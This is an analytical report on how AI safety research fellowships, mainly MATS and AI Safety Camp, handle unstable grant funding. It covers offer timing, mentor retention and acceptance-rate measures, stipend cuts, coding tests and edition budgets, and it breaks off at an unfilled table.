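# Mentor Retention and Cohort Selection in AI Safety Fellowships under Unstable Funding

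## How a mentored fellowship is staffed, timed and paid for

An AI safety fellowship is a short research program, usually two to four months long, for people who want to work on reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Each participant, or fellow, does a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who usually takes on fellows alongside a job at an AI company, a nonprofit or a university. The fellows in one run of a program form a cohort. Most programs depend on grants that cover one cohort or one year, after which a funder must decide whether to pay for the next. This decision, called the renewal, can come after the organizer has made promises to mentors and applicants.

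The best-documented program is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), which runs in Berkeley and London. By its own count, MATS has supported over 500 researchers and worked with more than 100 mentors since late 2021. Fellows should expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Staff called research managers also check on progress and help when a project stalls. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend for 12 weeks and $24,000 for computing, along with housing, meals and travel.

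A stream consists of the fellows and projects under one mentor or team of mentors, and each funded place in it is called a slot. After the main program, some fellows continue for another six to twelve months in an extension phase.

Other programs cost less per person. Kairos (2025) runs SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, as three months of part-time, mostly remote work, which avoids the cost of housing. Pivotal (2026) brings about 25 fellows to London for nine weeks.

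### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and forecasts $1 billion for 2026. It also estimates 2025 grants of $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and about $3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants and whose closure became public in 2026. A program can therefore have many donors and still depend on one. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists many gifts, but Coefficient Giving and its main funding partner, Good Ventures, account for about 96% of the cash received in 2025.

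AI companies have also started their own fellowships. Anthropic provides the funding and mentors for its program, which has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. OpenAI offers a stipend, computing support and mentoring from its own staff. A company can cut its program too, but the organizers do not have to wait for an outside grantmaker before they write to applicants.

For other fellowships, the timing of a grant matters almost as much as its size. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and planned to announce recommendations in September. A full round takes six to eight months, and payment follows the recommendations. The people who judge applications change from round to round, and a past grant doesn't guarantee another. The fund's Speculation Grants are faster, reaching most organizations within a month of approval. Coefficient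 Giving accepts applications from training and mentorship programs at any time under its call *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, and promises most decisions within three months.

People disagree about whether money or staff time is now scarcer. Coefficient Giving's May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued that staff were the constraint and that with one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. A commenter questioned this because he thought MATS and some other organizations could each make good use of another $10 million. The reply suggested that a group might want to diversify its funders, that its extra plans might fall below the funder's bar, or that it might be waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody had time to investigate soon. Coefficient Giving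 was advertising grantmaking jobs, so it had a reason to stress the shortage, and the post gives no figures for how long renewals wait. Still, the funder acknowledged that a good program may have to wait for an answer even when money is plentiful.

### The order of commitments

Fellowships usually recruit mentors before fellows. SPAR closed mentor applications for its autumn 2025 round on 20 July and opened mentee applications a week later. Pivotal used to select fellows and then find them mentors, but it reversed the order and let applicants choose among named researchers. Pivotal's *Applications open* (2025) called this a "mentor-first approach". MATS recruits mentors further ahead. In August 2026, according to its *Mentors* page, it was accepting mentor applications for both the winter and summer 2027 cohorts, so a mentor could apply most of a year before the work began.

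For its winter 2027 program, for example, MATS opened applications on 18 August 2026 and closed them on 6 September. It tests applicants centrally throughout September. Applicants for empirical research take one or two standardized assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours, and those who pass choose the streams they want. From October to early November, mentors read the applications to their own streams, often interview applicants or set them another task, and rank the applicants. Applicants also rank the streams, and a matching process uses both sets of rankings to give each successful applicant a single offer. MATS plans to send offers in early to mid-November, for a start on 19 January.

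That leaves roughly nine weeks or more between offer and arrival, during which a fellow can give notice at a job and apply for a visa. The organizer has to find a bed and a desk for each fellow, and may have to put down deposits before it knows the final number. The program starts 19 weeks after the application deadline. Pivotal allowed eight weeks in 2026, from 3 May to 29 June, and SPAR's mentees had under four.

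A late grant decision can come at any point in this timeline. If an organizer with the MATS winter calendar had applied to Coefficient Giving on the day fellowship applications opened, an answer three months later would have come on 18 November, after offers were due. If the organizer had applied to the SFF's April round instead, the answer would have come in September, in time for the offers but well after the organizer had lined up its mentors.

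A cut does more damage the later it comes. Before applications open, an organizer can still drop a stream, though this disappoints a mentor who had set time aside. During testing, the organizer can change the number of slots without breaking a promise to any applicant, but mentors are then ranking people without knowing how many they may take. Once offers are out, a cut takes a place away from someone who may already have quit a job, and after that there are also leases to pay for.

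Cohorts can also overlap. MATS (2026) moved to three cohorts a year, with the first autumn cohort running from 28 September to 4 December. Winter offers will therefore go out in November, while the autumn fellows are still working, and one delayed renewal could affect two cohorts at different stages.

### An organizer's four choices

An organizer who hasn't heard from the funder by the offer date can wait, which avoids promising money that may never come. But waiting leaves applicants and mentors unable to settle their plans, and it probably weakens the cohort, since the strongest applicants are the most likely to hold another offer with an earlier deadline. It also leaves less time to arrange visas and housing.

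A program still waiting for a grant can make conditional offers, telling applicants that they have a place if the money comes through. This keeps the program on schedule, but the fellow bears the risk that the grant falls through. Such an offer is much easier to accept for someone with savings and a flexible employer than for someone who needs a visa, so the condition may change who joins. Funders also attach conditions. For a fellowship in Cape Town, Manifund's *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* records a $100,000 pledge from the Cooperative AI Foundation that depended on the organizers raising another $35,000.

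The third option is to commit from reserves. This is limited by the program's runway, which is how long it can operate on the money it already holds. A hypothetical program with $1.5 million in the bank and fixed costs of $100,000 a month has a runway of 15 months. If it promises 45 places at $25,000 each, it commits $1,125,000, and the remaining $375,000 covers less than four months of fixed costs. Fellows get firm offers, but the organization then depends on its funding being renewed to survive. Runway also doesn't always include money for fellows. In an appeal for donations, MATS described an Open Philanthropy grant that covered its running costs for 12 months but not the cost of another cohort.

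Starting small and adding places is the most flexible of the four. While it was raising money for summer 2024, MATS published a first list of mentors and hoped to announce more "as we confirm additional funding". It quoted donors a marginal cost of $24,400 for each additional fellow, excluding fixed costs such as core staff, so a gift of $244,000 would pay for ten more places. But when places are added late, mentors have less time to choose fellows, and the best applicants may have gone elsewhere. A program may also begin below a useful size. The Cape Town fellowship had money for six fellows, but its organizers thought 12 to 15 ideal because much of what fellows gain comes from one another.

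### Counting mentors and applicants

Two measures describe whether mentors come back. The returning share is the fraction of a cohort's mentors who mentored in any earlier cohort. The retention rate is the fraction of a cohort's mentors who mentor again in the next one. The two measures have different denominators and can move in opposite directions.

If a program grows from 20 mentors to 40 and 15 of the original 20 return, the retention rate is 75% (15 of 20) and the returning share of the new cohort is 37.5% (15 of 40). If a program shrinks from 40 mentors to 20 and 15 of the original 40 return, the retention rate is 37.5% and the returning share is 75%. Retention in the shrinking program could not have exceeded 50%, even if all 40 mentors had wanted to return, because there was room for only 20.

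Readers cannot tell from either number why a mentor left. The mentor may have declined to return, perhaps because the dates were uncertain or a new job left no time, or the program may not have invited them back, because it lacked money or preferred somebody else. A list of names looks the same in both cases. The second is possible at MATS, where 115 prospective mentors applied for summer 2025 and 57 took part, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. Some of the others may have withdrawn, but with so many applicants MATS almost certainly turned people away. To separate the causes, an organizer would have to publish how many past mentors it invited back and how many refused, ideally with their reasons.

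The acceptance rate, admitted fellows divided by applicants, has a similar weakness. Take an invented program with 400 applicants and 60 places:

| Situation | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original budget | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Budget cut | 400 | 45 | 11.25% |
| Budget cut, fewer applicants | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| Original budget, more applicants | 533 | 60 | about 11.25% |

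In the third row, the program loses a quarter of its places but the rate stays the same. In the fourth, the rate falls as much as it did after the cut, although the budget is unchanged. The rate alone therefore cannot show a funding effect. Readers also need the separate numbers of applicants and places, and some idea of what else changed. Applicant numbers depend on many things besides money, including the length of the form. For example, MATS shortened its application for summer 2026 so that most people could finish it in one to two hours.

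The acceptance rate is an even weaker guide to quality, because it is 11.25% whichever way an organizer cuts 15 slots. The organizer can take one slot from each of 15 streams, so that each mentor loses the last person on their list. Or the organizer can close a few streams and lose those mentors' first choices, some of whom may have no other stream that suits them.

### The contraction of late 2022 and 2023

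This example dates from 2022, when the field had much less money than it has in 2026. The FTX Future Fund was a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and its staff resigned on 10 November 2022 as the exchange collapsed. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, wrote that they could no longer process grants. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, reported that the team expected the fund to default on many grants it had already committed. Anyone who had hired staff or offered places based on such a commitment could no longer count on the money, even with a signed promise.

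Open Philanthropy responded to the loss with a soft pause on new commitments in its longtermist programs, which included AI safety. To set a new bar for funding, it ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months alongside some made by FTX-linked funders. In January 2023 it announced that it had ended the pause and raised the bar.

The LTFF had paid $316,000 in June 2022 to support MATS, then called SERI MATS. The fund's bar for grants also rose at the end of 2022. In a report titled *April 2023*, which covers the fund's grants since January 2022, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants it made earlier in 2022. Meanwhile, applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. About 45% of the fund's money in 2022 had come from Open Philanthropy, so applying to both diversified a program's funding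 less than it appeared to.

On 3 July 2023 the LTFF held $992,870.53 in reserve. It had been spending about $1 million a month, so without new donations the money would last roughly one month. Bergal and colleagues temporarily put on hold the bottom 40% or so of the grants that had cleared the higher bar. Some of the pressure came from fellowships. In a fundraising appeal that year, *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, one contributor noted that many SERI MATS participants were asking the fund for money to continue their projects, and that these requests were better than usual and "highly time-sensitive".

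## MATS, winter 2023–24: a cohort chosen on a short budget

MATS recruited its fifth cohort in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the LTFF's reserve had fallen to about one month's spending. In an appeal that November, MATS told donors that it had money for about 50 fellows and 23 mentors. Up to seven more researchers were interested in mentoring, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley and other groups. With them, MATS could have taken another 10 to 15 fellows at $21,000 each, or $210,000 to $315,000 in total.

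The cohort that began in January had 63 fellows, about as many as MATS had hoped for. It still had 23 mentors.

MATS (2023) opened applications on 20 October with a notice that it was short of funding and accepting donations. It made its appeal in *How would your project use extra funding*, an online thread for a fundraising week that ended on 21 November.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October 2023 | MATS opens applications |
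| 10 November | Applications close for Neel Nanda's stream |
| 17 November | Applications close for most other streams; Nanda's decisions are due |
| 20 November | Nanda's remote training begins |
| 21 November | The fundraising week ends |
| November, day unknown | Open Philanthropy awards three grants |
| 8 January 2024 | The main program begins in Berkeley |
| 15 March | The main program ends |

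Nanda, whose stream studied the inner workings of neural networks, had to commit first. His decisions were due on 17 November and training began three days later, while MATS was still asking donors for money.

The other mentors had 52 days between the deadline and the start of the program to choose their fellows, and the fellows had to arrange travel in the same period. The calendar for winter 2027 allows 19 weeks. MATS warned applicants from outside the United States that a B-1 visitor visa could take much longer than the three-day online authorization open to citizens of some countries. A place that MATS could confirm only in December was therefore easier for a British applicant to take up than for an Indian one.

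### What the November grants covered

Two charities handled the money. AI Safety Support paid the fellows' stipends, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) took donations for the program. Open Philanthropy recommended $732,631 for AI Safety Support, specifically for winter 2023–24. It also recommended two grants to BERI totaling $2,641,368, but described these as general support for MATS and did not tie them to a cohort.

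The three grants total about $3.4 million, but that was not the winter budget. If all the BERI money had been available for winter, it would have paid for about 125 extra fellows at $21,000 each, and MATS would have had little need to appeal for funding for 15. Some of it presumably went to salaries, rent or later cohorts. One of the two grants may be the 12-month grant for running costs that MATS mentioned to donors, but that is a guess.

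It is also uncertain when MATS learned of the grants. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) gives November 2023 as the award date for the BERI grants, and Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) has the same month in its title, but MATS may have heard earlier or later. If it already knew about the grants when it made the appeal, they probably helped fund the first 50 fellows. If it heard afterwards, they may have paid for some of the growth from 50 to 63.

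The winter grant to AI Safety Support was 41% smaller than the $1,240,840 that Open Philanthropy had given the same charity for the summer 2023 cohort. The stipend had also fallen, and the two charities may have divided the costs differently, so the smaller grant may not reflect a funding cut.

Smaller donors, giving through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, paid for 8.5 additional winter fellows at $22,400 each, according to MATS. Their gifts, about $190,000 in total, would account for most of the 13 fellows above the original 50, unless MATS had already counted some of that money when it made the appeal. In its retrospective on the cohort, MATS thanked Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and the Manifund donors, and wrote that it could not have run the program without them. It also described the winter program as funding-constrained, so the November grants did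 not end the shortage.

### Whether the waiting mentors joined

MATS did not name the seven researchers in its appeal, so the only way to look for them is to compare lists of mentors. The first announcement had 17 names. A later version, MATS (2023), had 22, adding Jesse Hoogland, Vanessa Kosoy, Daniel Murfet, Caspar Oesterheld and Francis Rhys Ward. The final roster of 23 adds David Lindner, Jessica Rumbelow, Jérémy Scheurer and Andy Zou to the list of 22 and omits Owain Evans, Ethan Perez and Buck Shlegeris.

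The four late additions are the most likely members of the waiting group, but MATS never identified them as such. Rumbelow had her own selection question for applicants, so she had probably joined before the deadline and may have been the 23rd mentor that MATS could already afford. Even if all four came from the waiting group, they filled one open place and three that other mentors had left. The appeal raised enough money for more fellows, but the program ended up with no more mentors than it had already budgeted for.

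MATS gave no reason for the three departures, and money may not have been involved. The mentor list had also changed for the summer 2023 cohort, when SERI MATS (2023) announced Daniel Kokotajlo as a mentor but he did not appear on the final roster. The departing mentors may also have found no suitable applicants. MATS's report on the summer cohort, by Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023), mentions one mentor who accepted no fellows because no application met their standards.

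The retrospective also gives two totals for the winter mentors, 20 in its introduction and 23 in the section on mentors, which names them all. MATS probably reached 20 by counting four mentors from one New York University team as a single mentor, though it doesn't explain the difference. The figures below use 23.

### Dividing the slots

MATS chose its mentors before its fellows, mainly because it thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Funding was another reason, because the number of fellows depended on how much MATS could raise, and that depended partly on how much funders liked the mentors. MATS therefore had to recruit mentors before it could tell them how many fellows they would have.

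Each mentor stated a maximum number of fellows. MATS's leadership then gave out slots according to how much it thought one more fellow would add in each stream. An experienced mentor might get four slots before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first fellow might add more than the eighth fellow in a large stream. Most mentors received fewer fellows than they had asked for. Some reached their maximum, and two went over it.

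This method protects the places that the organizer values most and lets a program keep many mentors on a small budget. The winter cohort had 2.7 fellows per mentor, compared with 4.0 in summer 2023. But the method depends on how well MATS's leaders can compare the value of a fellow across very different kinds of research, and they published no scores or rankings that would let others check those comparisons.

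MATS also concentrated on its next program and was unlikely to save much money for a later one if that money could pay for another fellow now. It called this approach "greedy" and defended it by saying that the applicants it only just rejected were generally quite talented. The policy gets more people into the current cohort but leaves less money in reserve if the next renewal comes late.

In its general account of the program, MATS called mentor time the limiting constraint. Yet most of the winter mentors had offered to take more fellows than MATS could fund, so for them the limit was funding. Even so, 95% of mentors said in MATS's survey that an additional fellow would have taken time from their own projects, and for 20% it would also have taken time from their other fellows. Mentors were apparently willing to give up that time until they reached the maximum number of fellows they had set.

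### A lower stipend

For the winter cohort, MATS and AI Safety Support lowered the stipend from $40 an hour to $30. One reader of the application announcement calculated that fellows would earn 41% less per week than in the previous year's program, and blamed the funding shortage. A reply instead cited a survey in which alumni had said quite low sums would be enough.

The retrospective supports both explanations. On average, the surveyed alumni would have joined for $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. About 35% would have joined without a stipend, and among the rest, the average was $3,486 a month. The new rate of $4,800 a month would have satisfied 85% of those surveyed. MATS also wrote that, with a fixed budget, a lower stipend let it fund more fellows, about 18 by its estimate.

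The stipend for ten 40-hour weeks fell from $16,000 to $12,000. At the new rate, 63 fellows cost $756,000, which would have paid for 47 at the old rate, so the cut accounts for 16 of the 18 additional fellows. The other two seem to come from Nanda's stream, where 24 trainees each received $4,800 instead of $6,400 for the month of training before the main program.

Adding the trainees brings the stipend bill to $871,200. At the old rate, the trainees' stipends would have used $153,600 of that, leaving $717,600, enough for about 45 fellows, 18 fewer than 63. MATS did not publish its calculation, but this one gives the same result.

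However, this calculation counts only stipends, and a fellow also needs housing, food and a desk. If the $21,000 in the appeal included the $12,000 stipend, as seems likely, a place at the old rate would have cost $25,000. The same total budget would have paid for about 51 fellows, so the cut made room for about 12. The higher figure is right only if the stipend money could not be spent on anything else, or if the other costs were already covered. MATS's budget also wasn't really fixed, since a lower cost per fellow might attract donations.

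By the same arithmetic, stipends for 50 fellows and 24 trainees would have come to $715,200. That is close to the $732,631 grant, which is consistent with MATS having already counted the grant when it made the appeal. But the grant would also have covered 61 fellows and no trainees, so the match may be a coincidence.

The alumni survey is poor evidence on whether the lower stipend kept good people away, as MATS partly acknowledged. Alumni already knew how useful the program had been to them, which applicants cannot know, and the survey excluded anyone who had stayed away because even the old stipend was too low. MATS replied that these problems would exist at any stipend, which is true but doesn't make the survey more informative about the people it missed. MATS knew of one person who had decided not to apply because of the pay, but still concluded that it could lower the stipend without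 harming the quality of its applicants.

The share of fellows who were students rose from 30% in summer 2023 to 48% in winter. A lower stipend could have this effect, because a student gives up less income than an engineer does. The rise is also surprising because most students have classes in winter. But MATS did not link the rise to the stipend, which is only one possible cause, since each cohort had only about 60 people and most of the mentors changed between them.

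Nanda admitted 30 people to his month of remote training and chose ten of them for the main program, based mainly on a two-week research sprint. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing they could not advance. MATS reports that 24 trainees received the stipend and that 15 others took part without one "due to funding constraints".

Those two groups add up to 39, but only 30 people were competing for places, so at least nine must have been auditors. MATS does not break the figure down, but some of the unpaid trainees may also have been competing. If so, the shortage favored applicants who could afford a month without pay.

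### Fewer coding tests

Many MATS projects require a lot of programming, and testing this skill takes mentors' time. At Ethan Perez's suggestion, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to test applicants' general programming skills. Ideally, everyone applying to a mentor in empirical research would have taken the test before the mentor saw their application, but the budget covered only 20–32% of each mentor's applicants.

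Because MATS saved money on tests, mentors had to read every application to decide who should take one, although the test was supposed to save them that work. One mentor had a similar complaint about coding interviews. After mixed messages about whether these were available, the mentor spent time deciding which applicants should have one, but no interviews took place. MATS later bought enough tests to screen applicants before the next program.

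Among accepted fellows, 40% had a perfect score of 600, compared with 15% of applicants. If both figures refer to people who took the test, those with perfect scores were about 2.7 times as likely to be accepted as the average test-taker. This mainly shows that mentors valued the skill the test measured, or saw the scores and used them. It isn't independent evidence that the fellows were good researchers. Mentors had also picked who took the test, so the 15% doesn't describe all applicants.

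Mentors also used the scores unevenly. Some applicants with perfect scores did not get in, and two mentors chose a disproportionate number of the lower-scoring fellows. One of those two turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect score, and later told MATS in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

### Who got in

MATS had 429 applicants for winter and accepted 15% of them. The rate ranged from 2.6% to 33% across mentors, so an applicant's chances depended heavily on which stream they chose. With only the original 50 places, the overall rate would have been just under 12%.

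Summer 2023 also had an acceptance rate of about 15%, but Rocket and colleagues included all 69 trainees, out of 461 applicants, and only 60 of them reached the main program. The winter figure leaves out the trainees whom Nanda did not take further. The share of applicants who reached the main program rose from 13.0% in summer to 14.7% in winter. By this measure, MATS was slightly easier to get into during the winter shortage than six months earlier.

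Rocket and colleagues described the summer program as short of funding too, and MATS had already divided slots according to the value of each additional fellow. Comparing the two cohorts therefore shows how MATS coped with two tight budgets, but not whom it would have admitted with plenty of money.

| | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 461 | 429 |
| Fellows in the main program | 60 | 63 |
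| Mentors | 15 | 23 |
| Hourly stipend | $40 | $30 |
| Fellows with a PhD or studying for one | 23% | 28% |
| Mentors' mean rating of technical skill | 7.0/10 | 7.4/10 |
| Mentors' mean support for continued research | 8.1/10 | 8.1/10 |

These numbers show no sign that the winter fellows were weaker. Mentors gave the same average rating, 8.1 out of 10, when MATS asked how strongly they believed a fellow should receive support to continue. They also judged that 43 of the 56 winter fellows they assessed could publish a first-author paper at a top conference within a year, and that 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company.

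But mentors rated people they had picked themselves, and only six mentors worked with both cohorts. Rocket and colleagues warned that each mentor had their own standards. The ratings also leave out everyone MATS rejected, the people a short budget affects most.

MATS gave two reasons for its demanding selection process. It expected most of its impact to come from a few exceptional fellows, so it needed tests that could tell the best applicants from the good ones. It also lacked the money and mentor time to accept every good applicant. MATS wrote that it would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant."

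MATS admitted that this would discourage some promising people from applying. Nanda, for example, asked applicants to spend about ten hours, and no more than 16, working on a small open research problem. Someone with a full-time job might struggle to find the time. MATS said past applicants and fellows often found the problems fun and useful practice, but it is unlikely to have heard from people who gave up on the application.

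MATS planned to be more selective partly because money was short and partly because of its experience with the summer program. After that program, Rocket and colleagues concluded that some fellows were unlikely to do research valuable enough to justify mentoring them, and that a better application process could have identified them. MATS would presumably have introduced coding tests even with a larger budget.

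MATS's first argument also bears on how much harm a shortage does. If a few fellows produce most of the value and MATS can spot them in advance, the last 13 places matter much less than the first 50. If MATS often misjudges applicants, some of the best will be among those it nearly rejected, so extra places are worth more and a strict filter is harder to defend.

The evidence suggests MATS misjudged some applicants, at least at the lower end. MATS said that it had admitted some weak fellows in summer and that many of the people it narrowly rejected were talented. It had not followed up on rejected applicants, so it could not say how many strong researchers it had missed.

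Losing a place also matters less to an applicant with a good alternative. Among the winter fellows, 24% expected that without MATS they would have done alignment research on their own, with no mentor. Another 21% would have worked at a technology company outside the field, and only 13% expected to do alignment research with a mentor. So MATS gave most of them supervision they did not expect to find elsewhere. The applicants it turned away may have been in a similar position.

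### Why most summer mentors were absent

Seven of the 23 winter mentors (30%) had taught in an earlier MATS program. Six of them had mentored in summer 2023: Jesse Clifton, Evan Hubinger, Jeffrey Ladish, Neel Nanda, Lee Sharkey and Alex Turner. Summer had 15 mentors, so the retention rate from summer to winter was 40%. The seventh, Vanessa Kosoy, was not in the summer program but was among the mentors SERI MATS (2022) announced for the previous winter.

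The returning share had been 67% in summer, when 10 of the 15 mentors had come back from the previous winter. It fell to 30% mostly because the number of new mentors rose from five to 16, while the number of returning mentors fell from ten to seven. The retention rate is also sensitive to one or two decisions. Evans and Perez had both mentored in summer and were on the winter list before they dropped off it. If they had stayed, the retention rate would have been 53%.

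A lack of places for mentors cannot by itself explain the nine absences. MATS had room for 23 mentors and gave 16 places to newcomers, so it could have fitted in all 15 summer mentors if it had wanted them and they had agreed. Money could still have mattered indirectly. For example, a mentor who expected only one or two fellows might have decided that the program wasn't worth the trouble, but no mentor is on record as leaving for that reason.

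Reasons other than money could have led MATS to favor a newcomer over a mentor who had done well the previous summer. MATS wanted to support a variety of research approaches and valued what it could learn by backing a new one. It also considered how each mentor would spend their time without the program, and saw less reason to help those who already had a good supply of students or recruits.

A summer mentor who returned might also have had no real break from supervision between July and March. Summer fellows who stayed for the extension phase worked until 1 January, usually with continued but less frequent help from their mentors, and the winter program began a week later. Some mentors had also hired their summer fellows and may have had less need for new ones. Others may have gone to one of the two programs that Constellation, a Berkeley office for AI safety researchers, was running at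 the same time.

When MATS asked the winter mentors what they would otherwise have done, 74% said mentoring had competed with projects they were already pursuing outside the program. At most 23 mentors answered, so each response accounts for at least four percentage points. The mentors were still fairly positive about MATS. Their average likelihood of recommending it to other researchers was 8.2 out of 10, though a mentor can recommend the program without planning to return. That average includes one score of 2, which MATS attributed to unusual circumstances.

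Far fewer of the surveyed mentors found that MATS had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than a ten-week program could deliver. Mentors who give up time on their own projects in the hope of getting useful help with them have less reason to return if the help falls short.

Other mentors valued the practice at mentoring. One estimated that the program had sped up their development as a mentor by three to six months, and planned to take two or three interns the following summer instead of one or two. Most of the winter mentors were new to MATS, so even on a short budget the program was training people who could supervise more fellows later.

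## AI Safety Camp: editions planned without secured funds

MATS responded to a budget shortfall by giving most of its mentors fewer fellows than they asked for. AI Safety Camp, which costs far less per person, instead ran its largest edition so far in early 2024, with two organizers and no money to pay them.

The camp began in 2018 and now runs online from January to April each year. According to *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp Virtual* (2025), anyone with a project idea and some research experience can apply to be a project lead, which earlier editions called a research lead. The organizers help successful applicants turn their ideas into plans and then open applications for team members. Each lead picks a team and guides its work. The camp asks everyone for 10 hours a week, so most people can keep a job or continue a degree.

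A lead does much of what a mentor does at MATS, usually with less experience. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, defended this arrangement in the discussion under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, a January 2024 appeal. She argued that leading one planned project is easier than mentoring in general, and that leads make up for much of their inexperience by working on the project themselves. In return, they get help with the project. The camp therefore doesn't keep busy senior researchers waiting to hear whether a grant has arrived, but it does need organizers.

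### Edition 9: stipends but no salaries

Some of AI Safety Camp's grants had come from FTX money. After the exchange collapsed, the camp froze $255,000 in case it had to give the money back. In June 2023 it also froze a year's salary for three staff. The operations coordinator had to leave, and Linsefors and her co-organizer Remmelt Ellen decided to run edition 9 as volunteers. They still had $99,000 from the SFF, but could spend it only on stipends for participants.

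The January notice came out just after the edition had started. The organizers wrote that they had no personal savings left to do this again and would "not run the 10th edition without funding."

Sources differ on how many people took part in edition 9. The notice lists 130 people in 26 projects, Linsefors's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*, from April 2024, gives 159, and the organizers have also used 150. The 159 may include project leads, since the camp had advertised 29 projects, and 130 team members plus 29 leads makes 159. But only 26 projects were running in January, so a few would need to have had two leads. People may also have joined late. The 150 looks like a rounding of 159. By any of these counts, edition 9 was far larger than the first eight editions, which had 251 participants in total, an average of 31.

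### Edition 10: enough for the organizers first

The organizers had opened a fundraiser on Manifund in December 2023 to pay themselves for edition 9 and fund later editions. By the time of the notice, donors had pledged $7,000, which Manifund would return unless the total reached $28,000. That sum would pay for a minimal camp, in which the organizers would help leads get started for two and a half months and then leave them to continue on their own. The organizers also drew up two larger budgets. For $58,000, two organizers would work for four months, with no stipends and no continuing support for teams. For $313,000, three would work for six months and participants would receive $185,000 in stipends.

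The fundraiser raised $65,500, but only after Ellen asked Manifund to extend the deadline by two weeks. In April, Linsefors announced there was just enough to pay the two of them for one more camp. They later found more money for back pay, a trial organizer and some stipends. Other private donors gave $7,500, and the SFF gave $30,000 through its faster speculation grants but no main grant.

The organizers knew by April 2024, nine months before edition 10 began, that it would happen, but not whether they could pay the participants. Team applications closed on 17 November, according to *AI Safety Camp 10*, and on 4 December the organizers were still asking for money for the next month's stipends, so people had to apply without knowing whether they would be paid.

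In the end the camp paid stipends only to research leads ($1,500 each) and team members from low-income countries ($1,000 each). It offered the $1,000 stipend to 42 people and turned down 81 other requests. The edition had 32 projects and cost $189,000, of which $110,000 went to three organizers and $76,000 to stipends.

### The price list for edition 11

In January 2025, as edition 10 was starting, the organizers were already raising money for edition 11. In *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*, Ellen told donors what the organizers could do with four different totals. With $15,000, he and his new co-organizer, Robert Kralisch, would support 10 projects without running a full program. With $40,000, they would run a full edition with 25 projects. With $70,000, they could hire a third organizer and host 35 projects, and with $300,000, they could host 40 and pay stipends.

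The camp also had an estimated $21,000 left over from earlier editions. Ellen included this in the $40,000 plan, bringing the two organizers' pay to $30,500 each. He seems to have included it in the $15,000 plan too, because $15,000 plus $21,000 exactly covers the two basic incomes of $18,000 he asked for. The table assumes the money was available at every funding level.

| Donations | Projects | Donations per project | Per project with the surplus included | Donations per added project |
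|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | 10 | $1,500 | $3,600 | – |
| $40,000 | 25 | $1,600 | $2,440 | $1,667 |
| $70,000 | 35 | $2,000 | $2,600 | $3,000 |
| $300,000 | 40 | $7,500 | $8,025 | $46,000 |

With the surplus included, the smallest plan costs more per project than the next two. It pays two organizers to stay available but supports only 10 projects. The second plan pays each organizer another $12,500, adds 15 projects, and replaces the informal arrangement with a full edition. The third adds one more salary and 10 more projects.

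The last step, from $70,000 to $300,000, is almost entirely stipends. Forty leads at $1,500 and 150 team members at $1,000 would receive $210,000, or $228,900 with the 9% administration fee, out of the extra $230,000. Ellen gave the number of people only as "150+", so the split between leads and team members is a guess, but he said the extra money would cover stipends. Most of the $46,000 in the table would therefore go to people in the other 35 teams, so it doesn't measure the cost of running another project. Ellen expected room for five more projects because stipends would reduce the load on the organizers.

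A reader of Remmelt Ellen's *We don't want to post again* (2025), the forum version of the appeal, suspected that stipends made up most of the cost and little of the benefit. Linsefors largely agreed, estimating that stipends made up 76% of the full budget and not much more than 20% of the value. She thought stipends for people in low-income countries were probably worth the money, but that it was better to save for future camps than to pay stipends to everyone else.

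The Manifund appeal raised $45,115. *AI Safety Camp 11* set 23 November 2025 as the deadline for team members, almost the same date as a year earlier. The edition went ahead in January 2026 with 27 public projects, close to the 25 Ellen had promised for $40,000.

The camp had also received a larger grant by then. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp*, a copy of the SFF's records, lists $90,000 from the fund's 2025 round and a pledge to match up to $110,000 in donations. The organizers planned to spend the matching money on expenses, a $10,000 increase in salaries, and stipends for people in low-income countries, but they did not bring back stipends for everyone.

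### Edition 12

The organizers again sought funding on Manifund for edition 12. In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp* (2026), Ellen asked for $90,000, which the SFF was still offering to match, so a successful appeal would have brought in $180,000. The first $126,000 would cover salaries, other running costs and up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The rest would extend the camp's runway and help pay for another organizer. This time the budget had no line for stipends.

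In late January, with 41 days to go, nobody had pledged anything. Donors later contributed some money, apparently about $40,000, since another version of the appeal gives $50,000 as the amount left to match. On the camp's usual calendar, the edition would begin in January 2027.

| | Edition 9 (2024) | Edition 10 (2025) | Edition 11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
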